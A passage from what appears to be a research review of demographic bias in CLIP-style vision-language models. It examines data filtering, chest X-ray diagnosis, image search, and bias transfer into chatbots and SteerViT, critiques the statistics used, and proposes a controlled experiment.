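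Images that CLIP grouped with Black faces passed the filter most often, and those it grouped with Asian faces passed least often. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions naming other identities. Language mattered more than gender. Of the pairs with English captions, 48% passed, compared with 30% of all pairs. English would therefore go from 35.5% of captions before filtering to about 57% afterwards. This is expected, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English.

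A difference in pass rates doesn't prove that CLIP favours one group's faces. Hong and colleagues point out that some groups' images may come from websites with more accurate captions. If photographs of men appeared more often on news sites, for example, even a filter that ignored gender would keep a larger share of them. To isolate CLIP's contribution, researchers could score edited photographs that differ only in the person's gender, each with the same neutral caption.

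Whatever the cause, the next model trains on a larger share of men. The effect could build up if that model then selects data for another. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a method in which a CLIP model repeatedly selects its own training data, and warns that this tends to favour examples that confirm what the model has already learned. The method includes a data-mixing step to counter this.

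Hong and colleagues didn't train models on the data before and after filtering, so the effect of filtering on a trained model's bias remains unmeasured. Their results do complicate the interpretation of Girrbach and colleagues' finding that LAION-400M contains more men than women, because the dataset's creators had also used CLIP to filter it.

### Chest X-rays

Healthcare was mentioned as a critical field in the 2024 argument. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a contrastive model for chest X-rays. Its developers started from OpenAI's CLIP weights and continued training on X-rays and radiologists' reports from a Boston hospital. CheXzero diagnoses by zero-shot classification. For pneumonia, it compares an X-ray with the texts "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

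The researchers compared how often the model missed a condition in different groups of patients. On 666 X-rays, the model detected three conditions about as accurately as three radiologists, or more accurately, but its gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists'. Of 48 findings examined in a Spanish dataset, 31 had missed-diagnosis rates that differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women, and 45 had rates that differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes, but only 163 X-rays showed such a tube, so this figure may rest on very few young patients.

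Some of these gaps may come from using one cut-off for everyone. In the Boston data, the groups in which the model missed illness more often also had fewer false alarms. One would expect this pattern if the model's "healthy" scores were higher for some groups than for others. A single cut-off would then miss more illness in the groups with higher scores, even if the model separated sick from healthy patients equally well in every group.

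The model's embeddings also contain a lot of demographic information. A simple classifier that used them to identify Black patients had an AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The radiologists were only slightly better than chance at identifying race.

These results show that a contrastive model can have serious group differences in a medical task, but not that the differences came from CLIP, which was originally trained on images from the web. An ordinary supervised classifier of similar accuracy also had group differences, which were larger than CheXzero's on the Boston test set and generally smaller on the other four datasets. Training the same network on the same X-rays from random starting weights would show how much the CLIP weights contributed.

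### Search with an unchanged model

The strongest evidence for downstream bias comes from systems that use a contrastive model without retraining it. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* compares bias in the embeddings (intrinsic bias) of two OpenAI CLIP models and BLIP-2 with bias in the search results they produce.

In one experiment, researchers scored each of 1,000 images of Black women in two ways. The first was a single-image version of the embedding association test, with 25 very pleasant and 25 very unpleasant words. The second retrieved the image's 500 closest matches from about 20,000 words and averaged the pleasantness ratings that people had given them. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between the two scores across the images. They did the same for other groups, for searches that started from text, and for associations with groups instead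 of pleasantness. The average correlation across 114 analyses was 0.83.

The two numbers agree partly because they are calculated from the same similarities. If an image is closer to "happy" than to "awful", its intrinsic score rises, and "happy" also ranks above "awful" in its search results. They don't have to agree perfectly, because the search covers far more words than the intrinsic measure. In one experiment with BLIP-2, the correlation was only 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. But a high correlation here is much less surprising than one between CLIP and a separately trained system would be.

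Another 42 of the 114 analyses are baselines that check, for instance, whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. Without them, the average is almost unchanged, at about 0.82.

A correlation within one group also can't show whether that group gets worse results than another. If every image of a Black woman retrieved words that were half a point less pleasant, the order of the 1,000 images and the rank correlation would stay the same, even though Black women as a group would be worse off. Comparing the average pleasantness of the search results across groups would measure the difference directly.

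This evidence suggests that a newspaper that searches its archive with an unmodified CLIP can get useful warning of what users will see by testing the embeddings. The newspaper could also check the search results directly, which takes little more computation.

### After joining a language model

A chatbot needs much more training on top of the encoder. *From Global to Local*, the paper in which bias rankings changed with the subject of the photographs, also tests whether the encoder's bias remains after that training. The researchers chose ten CLIP models with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They attached each one to the language model Phi-3 and froze both, so that training changed only a two-layer connector between them. They trained all ten systems on the same captions and instructions.

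The researchers then compared bias in the original CLIP models with bias in the finished systems. For CLIP, they used MaxSkew, which measures over-representation in search results, and differences in retrieval accuracy between groups. For the finished systems, they measured differences in answer accuracy and caption quality, and links between a person's group and the words the system produced. Combining these measures with different sensitive attributes gave 28 correlations.

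None of the 28 results was statistically significant. The strongest, 0.61 (p = 0.06), compared ethnicity bias in CLIP with skin-tone bias in the finished system. If the tests were independent, there would be an 82% chance of at least one result that strong even if no bias transferred.

But ten models are too few to rule out weak transfer. With ten, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.5 would produce a significant result only about three times in ten. If the true correlation were 0.5 in all 28 comparisons, about eight should be significant, so transfer that strong in every comparison looks doubtful, although the tests share the same ten models and aren't independent. A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily have been missed.

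A study would need about 85 encoders to detect a true correlation of 0.3 four times out of five. Yang and colleagues attached nearly that many, 70, to language models. Running bias tests on those finished systems, or at least on the ones with contrastive encoders, would test transfer much better and require no new training.

*From Global to Local* offers an explanation for the weak correlations. Because the language model is frozen, every connector has to translate its encoder's output into the same space, so the ten systems may end up representing images in much the same way. To check this, the researchers measured how similar each model's representations were for every pair of photographs in PHASE, the web photographs described earlier. They then compared the models' lists of millions of similarities with one another. The average similarity between lists was 0.940 for the original CLIP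 models and 0.994 at the output of the trained connectors. The researchers conclude that the encoder's original bias becomes largely irrelevant.

The rise to 0.994 is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems. The researchers compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is high for any two lists of positive numbers that are all roughly the same size. Suppose one model gives two pairs of photographs similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.9. The models rank the pairs in opposite orders, but the cosine similarity between their lists is 0.993. The correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, is −1. The connectors may have converged, but correlation would be a better test.

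The measures might also disagree simply because retrieval accuracy and MaxSkew depend on both of CLIP's encoders, while the finished systems keep only the image encoder. Measuring bias in the image embeddings alone, before and after training, would avoid this problem.

The amount and content of the later training probably matter too. *From Global to Local* cites Wang and Russakovsky (2023), who found that a vision model's earlier bias carried over to a new task if the data for that task was scarce or biased. Data was not scarce for the ten systems, which trained on more than half a million captioned images and then on a range of question-answering data. If a small company fine-tunes CLIP on a few thousand pictures, more of the original bias may survive.

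### Bias that the encoder didn't have

Later training can also add bias. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) audits SteerViT, a model that highlights the part of a picture that a text describes. SteerViT adds layers to a frozen image encoder so that the text can steer it. The main version uses DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, so this version isn't a contrastive vision-language model.

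The researchers arranged pictures of four people in a grid and gave SteerViT a text that didn't single out any of them. They repeated each test with the people in different positions, then recorded whom the model highlighted most. When the grid showed two men and two women, the model selected a woman for "the person" only 15.4% of the time. When it showed four women of different races, the model selected the Black woman for "the man" 75.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The model also selected the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for words such as "thief" than for names of occupations. On real photographs of several people, this difference was only 2.6 points.

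With steering switched off, the parts of the picture that stood out most to the encoder didn't favour men or Black women. This control is limited because the encoder doesn't receive the text when steering is off, so "thief" and "doctor" necessarily give the same result. An experiment that changed the text in only some of the added layers provides better evidence. When only the last two of the six layers received the actual text and the others received "the person", the model reproduced 93% of the crime effect. The words "criminal" and "thief" don't appear in the captions that SteerViT's developers used to train these layers, and the separate text encoder didn't link crime words with Black people.

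The image encoder still seems to affect the size of the bias. The developers released versions of SteerViT with other encoders, including two contrastive ones. MAE, like DINOv2, learns from images alone.

| Image encoder | Extra selection of the Black person for crime words (points) | "The man" selects the Black woman | "The person" selects a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, main version | 9.2 | 75.6% | 15.4% |
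| MAE | 3.0 | 62.6% | 31.7% |
| SigLIP | 4.5 | 55.2% | 37.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.3 | 46.8% | 31.2% |
| No bias | 0 | 25% | 50% |

All four versions have the same kinds of bias, and the contrastive encoders are not clearly the worst. Nobody has checked whether the differences between versions match differences in the encoders' own bias.

SteerViT shows a racial crime bias even though its encoder never learned from text. Azizi and colleagues ran the same test on four other models that locate things in pictures: CLIPSeg, Grounding DINO, SAM 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. None showed the crime association, with differences between −1.0 and 0.6 points. This includes CLIPSeg, even though it is built on CLIP, which has given crime-related labels and search results at different rates for different races. However, CLIPSeg's gender stereotypes about occupations were stronger than SteerViT's.

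A developer who audited only the image encoder would therefore have missed SteerViT's bias. A standard accuracy test of the finished model would not have revealed it either, because SteerViT recognised gender correctly in 94–99% of single faces for every race and showed the bias only when it had to choose between people.

Azizi and colleagues also reduced the bias without changing the image encoder. They retrained the added layers to treat the four people alike when the text gave no reason to prefer one, and gave the model a way to decline. The crime effect fell from 9.2 points to 1.4, and the model selected the Black woman for "the man" 29.4% of the time, down from 75.6%.

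### Separating the two reasons

Nearly all of this evidence concerns contrastive models as components of other systems. The case for studying them because of this role is strongest for search, where the contrastive model produces the results itself. For data filtering, Hong and colleagues measured a change in the training data but not in the models trained on it. For chatbots, the tests so far have found no reliable link between an encoder's bias and the finished system's bias.

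Contrastive models could be good stand-ins for chatbots even if chatbots inherit none of their bias. The best evidence that findings carry over to other systems is the similar linear fits for CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This evidence is weaker because the two models often share a text encoder and both trained on web data filtered by CLIP.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) compares the two kinds of model more directly, though in how they judge images rather than how they learn. CLIP and two generative models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, scored how stereotyped a set of generated images was. On average, all three rated the images as leaning towards the stereotype. On individual images, CLIP's scores correlated at only 0.22 with Qwen3-VL's and 0.25 with Gemma-4's, while the two generative models' scores correlated at 0.45 with each other. CLIP can apparently detect the same general tendency as the other models,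 but it is a poor substitute for them in judging a particular image.

Comparing existing chatbots won't isolate the image encoder's effect on bias. Molmo2-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, for example, all use the language model Qwen3-8B with different image encoders, but their developers also trained them on different data, so a difference in bias could come from either the encoders or the data.

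A cleaner experiment would start with two versions of one dataset, the original and one balanced for gender and occupation. Researchers would train a contrastive encoder on each version, then build these six systems around the same language model:

| System | Contrastive encoder trained on | Later image-text training on |
|---|---|---|
| A | original data | original data |
| B | balanced data | original data |
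| C | original data | balanced data |
| D | balanced data | balanced data |
| E | none | original data |
| F | none | balanced data |

Systems E and F could feed pixels directly to the language model, as Gemma-4-12B does. All six systems would answer the same questions about edited photographs that differ only in the person's gender, and the researchers would compare the probabilities of fixed answers such as "nurse" and "doctor". Each system would need several training runs, because a difference of a few points between single runs could be due to chance.

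If B is less biased than A, the encoder's bias persists through later training, so contrastive models matter as components of other systems. If F is less biased than E, balancing the data also reduces bias in systems without a contrastive encoder. Contrastive models are then useful stand-ins for those systems, provided that bias falls by a similar amount in both.

Either result could occur without the other. If B is no better than A but F is clearly better than E, replacing a chatbot's encoder with a less biased one would achieve little, but researchers could still use small contrastive models, which take little compute, to find out which ways of balancing data work. If B is better than A but F is no better than E, a less biased encoder is worth installing, but researchers shouldn't expect balancing the data in the same way to work in a model without one.

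Comparing A with C would show whether developers who can't retrain their encoder can still correct the chatbot. If C is much less biased, they can do so through the chatbot's later training, as Azizi and colleagues did with SteerViT's added layers.
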